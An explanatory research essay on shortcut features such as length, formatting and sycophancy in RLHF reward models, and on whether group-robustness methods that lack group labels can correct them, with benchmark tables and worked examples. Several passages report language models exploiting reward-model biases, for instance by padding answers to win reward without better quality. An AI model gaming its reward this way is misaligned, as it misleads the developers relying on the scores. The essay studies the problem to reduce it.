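# Group-robustness methods without group labels as a remedy for shortcuts in reward models

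## Reward models, shortcuts and hidden groups

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and estimates how good people would find the response. Its estimate is a single number, called the reward. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model toward answers that score well. Because human judges are slow and expensive, the reward model learns from a fixed set of their judgments and can then score as many answers as training requires.

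Reward models are known to give high scores for features that merely tend to accompany good answers, such as length, bullet points or agreement with the user. Researchers found the same fault earlier in image and text classifiers and developed group-robustness methods to remedy it. These methods aim to raise accuracy on the examples where the misleading feature suggests the wrong answer. Many of them need someone to label those examples beforehand. Others need fewer labels or none, which makes them attractive for preference data, where such labels hardly exist. Whether they work for reward models depends on how reward models learn and on what counts as a "group" when the data come in pairs.

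### Training on preference pairs

A preference pair holds a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The choice usually comes from a human annotator, though some datasets infer it from upvotes on a web forum or produce it artificially. To turn such pairs into a training signal, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. It gives the probability that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ as

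P(y⁺ over y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The margin is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's reward. A margin of 0 gives the chosen response a 50 percent probability of being preferred, and a margin of 2 gives it 88 percent. The loss on a pair is −log σ(margin), which is about 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at 2, and 2.13 at −2, where the rejected response has the higher reward. Standard training, also called empirical risk minimization, adjusts the network to minimize the average loss over all pairs.

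The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' rewards, so length can help the model rank a pair only if one response is longer. Each pair's gradient is weighted by σ(−margin), the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong ranking. This weight is close to zero for pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin and close to one for badly misranked pairs.

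Once trained, the reward model supplies the target for the language model π. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, give the usual objective:

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

The first term is the average reward of the answers π generates. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from the model it started as, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this change. The objective does not distinguish a high reward that an answer deserves from one that the reward model assigns by mistake.

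### Length as a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the chosen response in the training data but does not determine its quality, or does so less than the model's scores imply. Ye and colleagues take the term from research on classifiers that recognize objects by background or texture. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use a stricter definition, calling a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all other features are fixed. Length seldom fully meets this definition, because a longer answer sometimes contains more of what the user needed.

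Length is still the best-studied case, largely because it is easy to measure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three open datasets: WebGPT (human judgments of answers to open questions), Stack (upvotes on technical answers) and RLCD (synthetic preferences over dialogue). They counted how often the longer response was chosen, then measured the correlation between length and reward among eight answers to the same prompt. Finally, they trained a language model against each reward model with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

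| Dataset | Longer response chosen | Correlation of reward with length | Mean answer length before and after PPO (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 |

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) audits a pool of about 155,000 human preference pairs and finds that people preferred the shorter response in 40.3 percent of them. The longer response therefore wins just under 60 percent of the time, which is consistent with the earlier range of 56 to 63 percent.

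The trained models turn this mild preference for longer responses into a much stronger one. On WebGPT, picking the longer response matches the human choice 55.7 percent of the time, which amounts to a correlation of roughly 0.11 between being longer and being chosen. The reward model's scores correlate with length at 0.72. The two correlations measure somewhat different things, but that doesn't explain so wide a gap. Singhal and colleagues attribute it to what happens during training. For most pairs, the difference between the two responses' scores stays near zero, which means that the model never learns much from them. The pairs it gets right by a wide margin are largely those in which the longer response was chosen, and its confident mistakes are mostly pairs in which the shorter one was chosen.

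The language model then exploits what the reward model has learned. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length on WebGPT, only 2 percent of the reward gain from PPO remained. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for reaching a target length, the language model's win rate against the starting model, as judged by simulated judges, was 56 percent, compared with 58 percent when they used the learned reward model.

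Other features show a similar pattern. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of responses from Skywork, a widely used training set. When only one response in a pair had list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5 percent of the time; when only one had technical jargon, they chose it 54.4 percent of the time. They also had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. Across length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, people on balance slightly disliked having more of the feature in these rewritten pairs (a correlation of −0.12 with their preference), while a reward model favored it (+0.36).

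### From groups of examples to groups of pairs

In classification, a group is usually a combination of the correct label and the misleading attribute. The standard example is Waterbirds, an image dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network under standard training reached 97.3 percent accuracy on average but 60.0 percent on its worst group. Group-robustness methods try to raise this worst-group accuracy.

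Preference pairs can be grouped by label and attribute, as in Waterbirds. If the two responses are presented in random order, the label is which response wins and the attribute is which is longer, giving four groups. But the order is arbitrary and the reward model scores each response separately, so the four groups reduce to two. In an aligned pair, the shortcut favors the chosen response, which in this example is the longer one. In a conflicting pair, it favors the rejected response. Pairs whose responses do not differ on the shortcut feature are neutral.

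The cutoff for the neutral group is a matter of choice. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) uses MultiPref, a dataset of judgments by 227 identified annotators, and counts a response as long only if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other response in the pair. When one response counts as long by this rule, it wins about 73 percent of the judgments. A lower threshold would move many pairs out of the neutral group.

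For an example with easy numbers, take 1,000 preference pairs, none of them neutral, with the longer response chosen in 600. There are then 600 aligned and 400 conflicting pairs. Suppose that three scoring methods produce these accuracies on a test set with the same mix:

| | Aligned (600) | Conflicting (400) | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule "longer wins" | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
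| Model A | 95% | 40% | 73% | 40% |
| Model B | 75% | 70% | 73% | 70% |

Models A and B each get 730 pairs right, so average accuracy gives a developer no reason to prefer either one, but model A does worse than chance on the conflicting pairs. These pairs also matter most once a language model trains against the scores, because it can lengthen any answer. If the reward model ranks a padded answer above a better short one, padding is the easiest way for the language model to get a higher reward.

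The same dataset shows why standard training uses length at all. Suppose a reward model's only input is which response is longer, and it adds a bonus w to that response's score. Its average loss is 0.6 · log(1 + e^(−w)) + 0.4 · log(1 + e^w), which is smallest at w = log(600/400), about 0.41, where it is 0.673, against 0.693 with no bonus. The improvement is tiny, but a network needs very little capacity or data to find it, whereas judging whether a technical answer is correct takes a good deal of both.

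### RM-Bench, a test with known groups

In ordinary preference data, a pair may conflict with the length shortcut because the annotators saw past length or because they made a mistake, and one has to guess which. The benchmark *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is built so that no guess is needed. It has 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable response. In chat, for instance, a language model inserted a factual error into the rejected response, and human annotators confirmed the error. In code and mathematics, unit tests and known answers determine which response is right.

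Every response then comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold type). In the chat domain the chosen responses average 40, 351 and 423 tokens respectively. Pairing each style of the chosen response with each style of the rejected one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which the benchmark sorts into three splits:

- Easy: the correct response has the richer style. These are aligned pairs.
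- Normal: both have the same style. These are neutral pairs.
- Hard: the wrong response has the richer style. These are conflicting pairs.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall score of nearly 40 models in the 2024 evaluation, at 70.1 percent. It scored 89.0 percent on Easy, 74.7 on Normal and 46.6 on Hard. The overall score doesn't show that the model did worse than chance when style favored the wrong response. On Hard mathematics it scored 28.4 percent.

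The pattern persists under standard training. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter reward model on an unmodified version of the Skywork data and measured 87.6, 70.6 and 42.4. They also note that the models most robust to length and formatting rely on a much more expensive method, curating 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million. The fault can therefore be fixed, at least where developers can pay for the data and know what to look for.

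*BiasReducer* (2026) uses a different kind of known group, made up of 1,000 human-judged pairs in which the losing response is at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and has at least as much Markdown. The labels record human preferences, so a high score shows that a reward model agrees with annotators despite the difference in style, but not that the winning answers were correct.

### Group DRO, for when labels exist

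If every training pair carries a group label, there is a direct remedy. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), in the form that Sagawa and colleagues gave it for neural networks, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimize over θ: max over groups g of (1/n_g) · Σ loss_i(θ), summing over the n_g examples i in group g.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. It draws a batch from one group, computes the loss, multiplies that group's weight by an exponential of the loss, and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then takes a training step scaled by the group's weight. Groups with high loss gain weight until the network improves on them. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies this scheme to preference data, training the language model directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

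Across the 1,000 pairs, the length-only model has a loss of log(1 + e^(−w)) on each aligned pair and log(1 + e^w) on each conflicting pair. Group DRO minimizes the larger of these losses, so it sets the length bonus w to 0 whatever the proportions of the two groups, while standard training sets it to 0.41.

Large networks can fit every training example. The loss is then near zero in all groups, so the maximum group loss, which Group DRO minimizes, carries no information. On CelebA, a task of recognizing hair color in photographs of celebrities where blond men are rare, Sagawa and colleagues got the same worst-group accuracy, 41.1 percent, from Group DRO as from standard training. When they stopped training early, Group DRO reached 88.3 percent, but average accuracy fell by about three points.

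Group DRO may also fail to correct a shortcut if the groups are poorly chosen. Ferrara and colleagues ran it on MultiPref with each annotator as a group. The resulting language model's answers were as long as those from ordinary preference training, or slightly longer. All the annotators tended to prefer longer answers, so no annotator's judgments formed a group in which length was misleading. Grouping by aligned and conflicting pairs would at least have separated the judgments that favored the longer answer from those that favored the shorter one.

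### Three meanings of "without group labels"

Group labels for length are easy to produce, since a script can count words and sort all 1,000 pairs. Methods that work without labels are more useful for features such as sycophancy or tone, where, as Ye and colleagues observe, annotations are hard to get. But "without labels" covers at least three different situations in this literature, and results from one do not necessarily hold in another.

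Some methods don't need group labels on the training data, but they do need someone who knows the shortcut to label a small validation set. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train a second model with extra weight on the examples that the first one got wrong. They use the labelled validation set to choose the weight and the length of the first training run, and they report that these labels are essential. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) places several other methods in the same class.

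If the validation data has no group labels either, a developer has to choose settings without seeing worst-group accuracy. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, argue that most supposedly label-free methods still rely on group labels for validation and lose much of their advantage without them. They propose replacing the missing labels with the predictions of a deliberately simple model, in both training and validation. They also point out that existing methods tacitly assume every group occurs in the training data. When they removed some combinations of shape and color from an image dataset, these methods did no better than standard training. Length meets this assumption, with 400 conflicting pairs in 1,000, but a feature that nearly always accompanies the chosen response would leave almost no conflicting pairs to reweight.

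**A developer may not know which shortcut the reward model relies on.** It could be apologetic phrasing, for example. Research on classifiers seldom tests this situation, since Waterbirds and similar datasets have a known shortcut. Automated search can help a little. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that looks for textual features that predict the label. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of human preferences, it found length, formatting and refusal phrases without being told to look for them. On one of the six subsets, it tested 95 candidate features and found none that predicted the label. This could mean either that the subset has no shortcuts or that the program can't express the ones it has. When the search does find a predictive feature, someone still has to decide whether the reward should depend on it.

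### The four premises of the remedy

The case for using these methods on reward models, put as strongly as it can be, rests on four premises.

1. A procedure without group labels can find the conflicting pairs, or enough of them.
2. Training differently on those pairs moves the reward model toward quality.
3. Developers can recognize success without group labels.
4. The shortcut carries nothing worth keeping.

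The training curves of Singhal and colleagues give the first premise some initial support, since their reward models' confident mistakes were mostly on pairs in which the shorter response won. The second premise does not follow from the first. In some of the 400 conflicting pairs the annotator rightly preferred a short, correct answer, and in others the annotator clicked carelessly. A method that gives extra weight to all of them increases the influence of the careless labels as well as the correct ones.

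The third premise is harder to meet for reward models than for classifiers. A bird classifier only has to label the test images correctly, but a reward model has to stay accurate on answers that a language model produces to get high scores from it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can distinguish removing a bias from shifting it onto another feature. The fourth premise holds in Waterbirds, where the background is irrelevant to the bird's species by design, but length is at least sometimes a partly valid feature. Group DRO would set the length bonus to zero in the 1,000 pairs even if most of the 600 longer answers had won because they were more complete.

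## Using training errors in place of group labels

A model that relies on a shortcut makes most of its mistakes on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Several methods published since 2020 therefore use these mistakes in place of group labels. Researchers developed these methods for classifiers, so the accuracies below are all for image, text or medical classification. The 1,000 preference pairs from the previous section, 600 aligned and 400 conflicting, show what would change for a reward model.

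### Just-train-twice

The best-known method is just-train-twice, which Liu and colleagues published in 2021. It has four steps:

1. Train an identification model on the full training set by standard training, and stop after T epochs (passes through the data).
2. Run this model on the same training set and collect the examples it gets wrong. They form the error set.
3. Put λ copies of each error-set example into a new dataset, along with one copy of every other example.
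4. Train a fresh model on the new dataset by standard training.

The final model therefore minimizes

λ · Σ loss_i (over the error set) + Σ loss_i (over all other examples).

Setting λ to 1 gives standard training. Liu and colleagues tuned both hyperparameters and used T = 60 and λ = 100 for Waterbirds, T = 1 and λ = 50 for CelebA, and T = 2 and λ = 6 for two text datasets.

A reward model gets a preference pair wrong when the margin is negative. Suppose that the identification model has learned only that longer responses win. Its error set is then exactly the 400 conflicting pairs, which is the best case for the method. If the final model can again use nothing but a length bonus w, its total loss is

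600 · log(1 + e^(−w)) + 400λ · log(1 + e^w),

which is smallest at w = log(600 / (400λ)). At λ = 1.5 the bonus is zero, as under Group DRO. At λ = 6 it is about −1.39, so the reward model would penalize length more than three times as heavily as standard training rewarded it. A factor of 100 makes sense on Waterbirds, where only about 5 percent of the images contradict their background. With 40 percent of pairs conflicting there is far less room for error, and the correct factor is the ratio of two group sizes that the developer, by assumption, does not know.

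### Why the first model must stop early

Just-train-twice works only if the identification model learns the shortcut before it learns anything better. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) had found that a shortcut displaces the intended feature only when it is easier to learn. They used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit has a usual color, and trained a network to name the digit when 99 percent of the images had that color. On test images with color and digit unrelated, it scored 50.3 percent, compared with 96.4 percent for a network trained on data without the correlation. When they trained a network to name the color instead, the same correlation barely lowered accuracy (99.97 against 100 percent).

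The loss curves showed the same order. Loss on the aligned images quickly fell to nearly zero, while loss on the conflicting images rose at first and fell only once the network had almost finished learning the aligned ones.

The errors are informative only during part of training. If training stops too soon, the model has learned nothing and the error set is close to the whole dataset. If it goes on too long, the network memorizes the exceptions and the error set is nearly empty. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues varied T from 20 to 100 epochs and found high worst-group accuracy between 40 and 60, with lower values on both sides. Sixty epochs can still count as early here because they used much stronger regularization and a learning rate one hundredth of the one they chose for standard training. The right T depends on these settings. *UNMASK* leaves just-train-twice out of one of its comparisons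 because BERT, a widely used text network, got only about 3 percent of the examples wrong, too few for upweighting to work.

Singhal and colleagues' training curves suggest that reward models learn the length shortcut early, and the paper warns that such easy features can dominate even in balanced data. Sycophancy is a less clear case because a network has to infer what the user believes before it can reward agreement, so it may not learn this shortcut much sooner than it learns to recognize a good answer.

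### The results of 2021

Liu and colleagues used four benchmarks. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, there was MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" tend to accompany contradictions. The fourth was CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, in which mentions of certain demographic groups tend to accompany toxicity. Worst-group accuracies were:

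| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR optimization | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just-train-twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO (labels on all training data) | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, just-train-twice raised worst-group accuracy by 16 points and closed three quarters of the gap between standard training and Group DRO, but on MultiNLI it closed less than half. Average accuracy fell on all four datasets, most on CelebA, where it dropped from 95.6 to 88.0 percent. Every method in the table, including standard training, was tuned on validation data with group labels. This is probably why standard training scores higher on Waterbirds here than the 60.0 percent that Sagawa and colleagues measured.

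Liu and colleagues checked the error sets against the training sets' group labels, which just-train-twice had not used. They looked for examples from the group on which standard training does worst, such as waterbirds on land.

| Dataset | Worst group's share of training data | Its share of the error set | Part of the group that the error set caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
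| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

The error sets included most of the worst group, but also many other examples. On Waterbirds, the published figures imply an error set of about 257 images. Roughly 49 showed waterbirds on land and 68 showed landbirds on water. Another 136 showed waterbirds on water, where the background gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that those images were included because waterbirds are the rarer class, at 23 percent of the training data.

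Removing the aligned waterbirds from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7 to 80.7 percent. When Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to upweight exactly the images that contradict the shortcut, they reached 75.9 percent on Waterbirds and 57.2 percent on CelebA, well below just-train-twice. Some of the method's success therefore comes from giving more weight to a rare class.

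**Preference pairs have no rare class, so reward models would not get this part of the gain.** Every pair has one winner, and the order of the two responses is arbitrary. MultiNLI is the closest of the four benchmarks to this situation because its three classes are equally common. Just-train-twice also gained least on MultiNLI (4.7 points), and the error set there was the least concentrated on the worst group.

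Later work gives more reason to suspect class balance. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, retrained only the last layer of an ordinary network on held-out data, drawing equally from each class. They used no group labels, even to choose settings. Compared with class-balanced standard training, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.4 to 80.4 percent on CivilComments and from 81.9 to 92.6 percent on Waterbirds, but fell from 69.2 to 64.7 percent on MultiNLI. The held-out Waterbirds images had equal numbers of land and water backgrounds within each class, so some of the balance came from the data.

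### Other methods that use errors or losses

Optimizing the conditional value at risk (CVaR) needs no separate identification model. Each step minimizes the average loss over the fraction α of examples that currently have the highest loss. If α is close to the size of the smallest group, this average is an upper bound on the worst group's loss, whatever the groups are. The weakness is that the selected examples keep changing. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues found that waterbirds on land made up between 1 and 10 percent of the selected images during training, compared with a constant 19 percent of the error set in just-train-twice. They then made just-train-twice behave more like CVaR by recomputing its error set during training. Worst-group accuracy was 72 to 77 percent when they recomputed it every 10 or 20 epochs, and 87 to 89 percent when they did so every 30 or 50.

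Learning from Failure trains two networks side by side. One is deliberately biased: it minimizes the generalized cross-entropy (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q. At q = 0.5, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 95 percent of its gradient and one with p = 0.1 keeps 32 percent, so training concentrates on what is already easy. The other network minimizes the ordinary loss, with each example weighted by

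W = loss_biased / (loss_biased + loss_debiased).

An example gets a weight near 1 if only the biased network has a high loss on it, and 1/2 if both networks have the same loss. The deliberate bias is essential. On Colored MNIST, Nam and colleagues reached 74.0 percent accuracy with the generalized loss, but only 49.9 percent, no better than standard training, when they trained the biased network with an ordinary loss. For a preference pair, p would be σ(margin). The Bradley-Terry loss already gives more weight to badly misranked pairs, and the factor p^q would offset some of that.

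In 2022 Zhang and colleagues proposed Correct-n-Contrast, which changes the network's internal representations as well as the weights on examples. According to *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023), the second model learns similar representations for examples that share a class but got different predictions from the first model, such as a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land. It also learns to separate examples from different classes that got the same prediction. The method reached 88.8 percent on CelebA, almost equal to Group DRO, but training took on average 6.5 times as long as standard training. Applying it to preference data would take some redesign, because a response has no fixed class and is "chosen" only relative to the response it is paired with.

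Qiu and colleagues' own method, Automatic Feature Reweighting, avoids the choice of T. It trains a network to convergence on 80 percent of the training data, then measures its errors on the remaining 20 percent. A network can memorize the exceptions it trained on, but it still does worse on similar examples that it has never encountered. The method freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on the held-out part, giving example i a weight proportional to

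β(y_i) · exp(−γ p_i).

Here p_i is the original network's probability for the correct label, γ controls how strongly the weights favor badly predicted examples, and β(y_i) is one divided by the number of examples in class y_i. A penalty keeps the last layer near its original values. At γ = 4.4, an example with p = 0.1 gets about 34 times the weight of an example with p = 0.9 in the same class. On Waterbirds, the four groups received 23, 15, 31 and 31 percent of the total weight at this value of γ.

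Worst-group accuracy was 90.4 percent on Waterbirds, 82.0 on CelebA, 73.4 on MultiNLI and 68.7 on CivilComments. The method needed 6 percent more compute than standard training, while just-train-twice needed about three times as much as standard training. The method would be easy to apply to a reward model, whose last layer usually turns a vector into one number. With σ(margin) in place of p_i and no classes to balance, a pair with a margin of −2 would get nearly 30 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 2.

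Results on CelebA showed a limit that probably applies to all methods of this kind. Blond women also belong to a rare class and have higher-than-average errors, and they outnumber blond men by more than ten to one, so they receive most of the added weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a small network to find the best possible weighting from the first model's predictions and the class labels, but it could not balance the groups either. With true group labels, last-layer retraining reached 86 percent instead of 82.

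### The need for labelled validation data

The researchers chose T, λ, α, q or γ, the regularization and the stopping point on a validation set with group labels. Liu and colleagues measured how much this matters by choosing the settings for average accuracy instead:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
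|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR optimization | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just-train-twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Without the labels, just-train-twice is about level with the 60.0 and 41.1 percent that Sagawa and colleagues got from standard training. This is expected, because the settings that help the worst group lower average accuracy by several points, so tuning for average accuracy does not select them. Liu and colleagues found that such tuning typically led to weaker regularization and longer training.

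A small number of labels can be enough. Just-train-twice still reached 86.9 percent on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set (119 images), but dropped to 76.0 percent with a twentieth, which would include only about seven waterbirds on land. On CelebA, a twentieth of the validation set (993 images) was enough. Qiu and colleagues got nearly the full benefit of Automatic Feature Reweighting on Waterbirds with five labelled images.

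Just-train-twice has a fairly narrow use in reward models because it needs group labels on a validation set for tuning. Length doesn't require an error set, since a script can count words and supply the labels for Group DRO. If nobody has identified a shortcut, nobody can label a validation set for it. The method best suits features such as sycophancy, which a person can label in a few hundred pairs but not in a hundred thousand.

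### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmark tables often don't show this dependence on validation group labels. For example, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy to pick the final checkpoint of every method, including those it lists as using no group labels. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) does mark just-train-twice as needing validation labels, and compares it with a method that needs neither labels nor retraining. That method improves worst-group accuracy from 45.9 to 63.8 percent on Waterbirds and from 43.4 to 53.8 percent on CelebA. Both results are far below those originally reported for just-train-twice, though the Waterbirds result comes from a smaller network.

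Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, ran the older methods again without group labels at any stage. They chose settings by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on whichever class the model handles worst, which needs only the ordinary labels. They added three medical datasets: CheXpert (chest X-rays), GRACE (patients with acute heart disease) and MIMIC-IV (intensive-care records). MARLA is their own method. Worst-group accuracies were:

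| Dataset | Standard training | Just-train-twice | CVaR optimization | MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 71.2% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 48.3% | 60.2% | 82.8% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 51.0% | 62.9% | 71.6% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 65.1% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 60.4% | 50.2% | 75.3% |
| GRACE | 93.3% | 67.2% | 88.7% | 94.2% |
| MIMIC-IV | 72.1% | 72.1% | 38.3% | 78.2% |

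Just-train-twice fell below standard training on four of the seven datasets, although the MultiNLI difference was within the variation between runs. It clearly helped only on CheXpert. Automatic Feature Reweighting was also unreliable, scoring 52.7 percent on GRACE and 74.2 percent on MIMIC-IV. Retraining the classifier on class-balanced data did better than just-train-twice on CelebA (69.6 percent) and CivilComments (67.8 percent).

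For Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, Gourabathina and colleagues copied the fully labelled results for just-train-twice from the 2021 paper, so the comparison reflects both tuning and differences between implementations. For GRACE, they ran both versions themselves, which makes the comparison cleaner. Full validation labels raised just-train-twice from 67.2 to 90.2 percent there, still below standard training.

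MARLA is the best evidence that errors can be useful without group labels. It weights held-out examples much as Automatic Feature Reweighting does, then finds the few directions in the network's representation along which the badly predicted examples vary most. It corrects the classifier only along those directions. When Gourabathina and colleagues let the correction change the whole last layer, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.1 to 82.0 percent on Waterbirds and from 75.3 to 56.4 percent on CheXpert. The restriction seems to prevent the damage that a badly chosen weighting can do. These results come from the method's developers and cover only classifiers.

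Worst-class accuracy does not carry over to reward models, however, because preference pairs have no real classes. When the order of the responses is randomized, "first response wins" and "second response wins" have the same expected accuracy, so worst-class accuracy is just average accuracy. Just-train-twice lost its advantage in 2021 when average accuracy was the criterion, and average accuracy cannot distinguish models A and B in the previous section. Worst-class accuracy can mislead even in classification. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) notes that most blond people in the CelebA validation set are women, so a high score on the blond class can hide poor results on blond men.

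A program can also produce the validation labels, as Tsirigotis and colleagues showed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) examined labels from SpRAy, a program that clusters explanations of a network's decisions. On one dataset, validation scores based on these labels had no meaningful relation to test performance, so choosing a model by those scores was about as good as choosing at random. SpRAy may have found a different shortcut from the one that mattered.

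A developer may also know some shortcuts and miss others. Gourabathina and colleagues simulated this on CivilComments by supplying validation labels for one demographic group at a time and testing on all the groups. Automatic Feature Reweighting averaged about 38 percent accuracy on the worst group, compared with 48 for standard training and 58 for just-train-twice, with wide variation between runs. A reward-model developer who tunes on length alone could pick settings that worsen an unlabelled shortcut such as sycophancy.

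The error set may not be stable. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, argue that even with clean labels, which examples have high loss depends on the model and how it is trained. Mislabelled examples add to the problem because they also have high losses. Instead of using errors, their method weights training examples by how closely they resemble a small reference set, which someone still has to label by group.

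## What misranked preference pairs contain

Just-train-twice assumes that the shortcut caused the identification model to misrank a pair, but preference data allows at least three other explanations. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg, and an annotator prefers "seven minutes for a soft yolk" to three paragraphs about eggs. If the short answer really was better, the pair conflicts with the length shortcut and deserves extra weight. But the annotator may have clicked on the wrong answer. Or the two answers may be so close in quality that the choice was nearly random. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the less preferred response 38 percent of the time when the true margin is 0.5. Or this annotator may like terse answers when most people would have wanted the explanation. The identification model gives a negative margin in all four cases and no other information about the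 pair.

### How often annotators disagree

Most preference datasets include only one label per pair, which hides any disagreement between annotators. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgments behind two of these datasets. Four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, and three to five judged each of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where no annotator had more than a slight preference. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who found it significantly better.

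Zhang and colleagues then read samples of these pairs and noted the causes, sometimes several for one pair. The most common were:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |

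People prefer longer answers on average, but in both datasets they disagree about length more than about anything else. Some of the pairs that contradict the length shortcut therefore reflect a different preference about length.

These figures are not error rates, because an annotator who disagrees with three others has not necessarily made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it cannot. For example, a dataset with annotator identities could reveal that one person tends to prefer short answers, but careless clicks would show no such pattern.

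Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small reward margin identifies contested pairs, and found that for Bradley-Terry models it did no better than guessing. They measured the probability that a randomly drawn contested pair looks more contested than a randomly drawn other pair, which is 0.5 for guessing. Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, and training on every annotator's label didn't help. Models that predicted a distribution of rewards for each response reached 0.62 and 0.65, but their training used several judgments per pair or graded scores, which most preference datasets lack.

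### The 1,000 pairs with wrong labels

To see what wrong labels do to an error set, suppose that annotators chose the worse response in 20 percent of the 1,000 pairs, at random. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, gives 5 to 20 percent as the range that covers most real annotation noise, so this is a pessimistic but ordinary case. The labels favor the longer response in 600 pairs. For random errors to produce that number, the longer response must really be better in about 667:

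| | Longer response chosen | Shorter response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better (667) | 533, correct | 133, wrong |
| Shorter response is better (333) | 67, wrong | 267, correct |
| Total | 600 | 400 |

A model that ranks by length alone misranks the 400 pairs in the right-hand column, of which about 133 (a third) are mislabelled. A model that judges quality perfectly misranks 200 pairs, all of them mislabelled. Just-train-twice would therefore do the most harm when its identification model is excellent.

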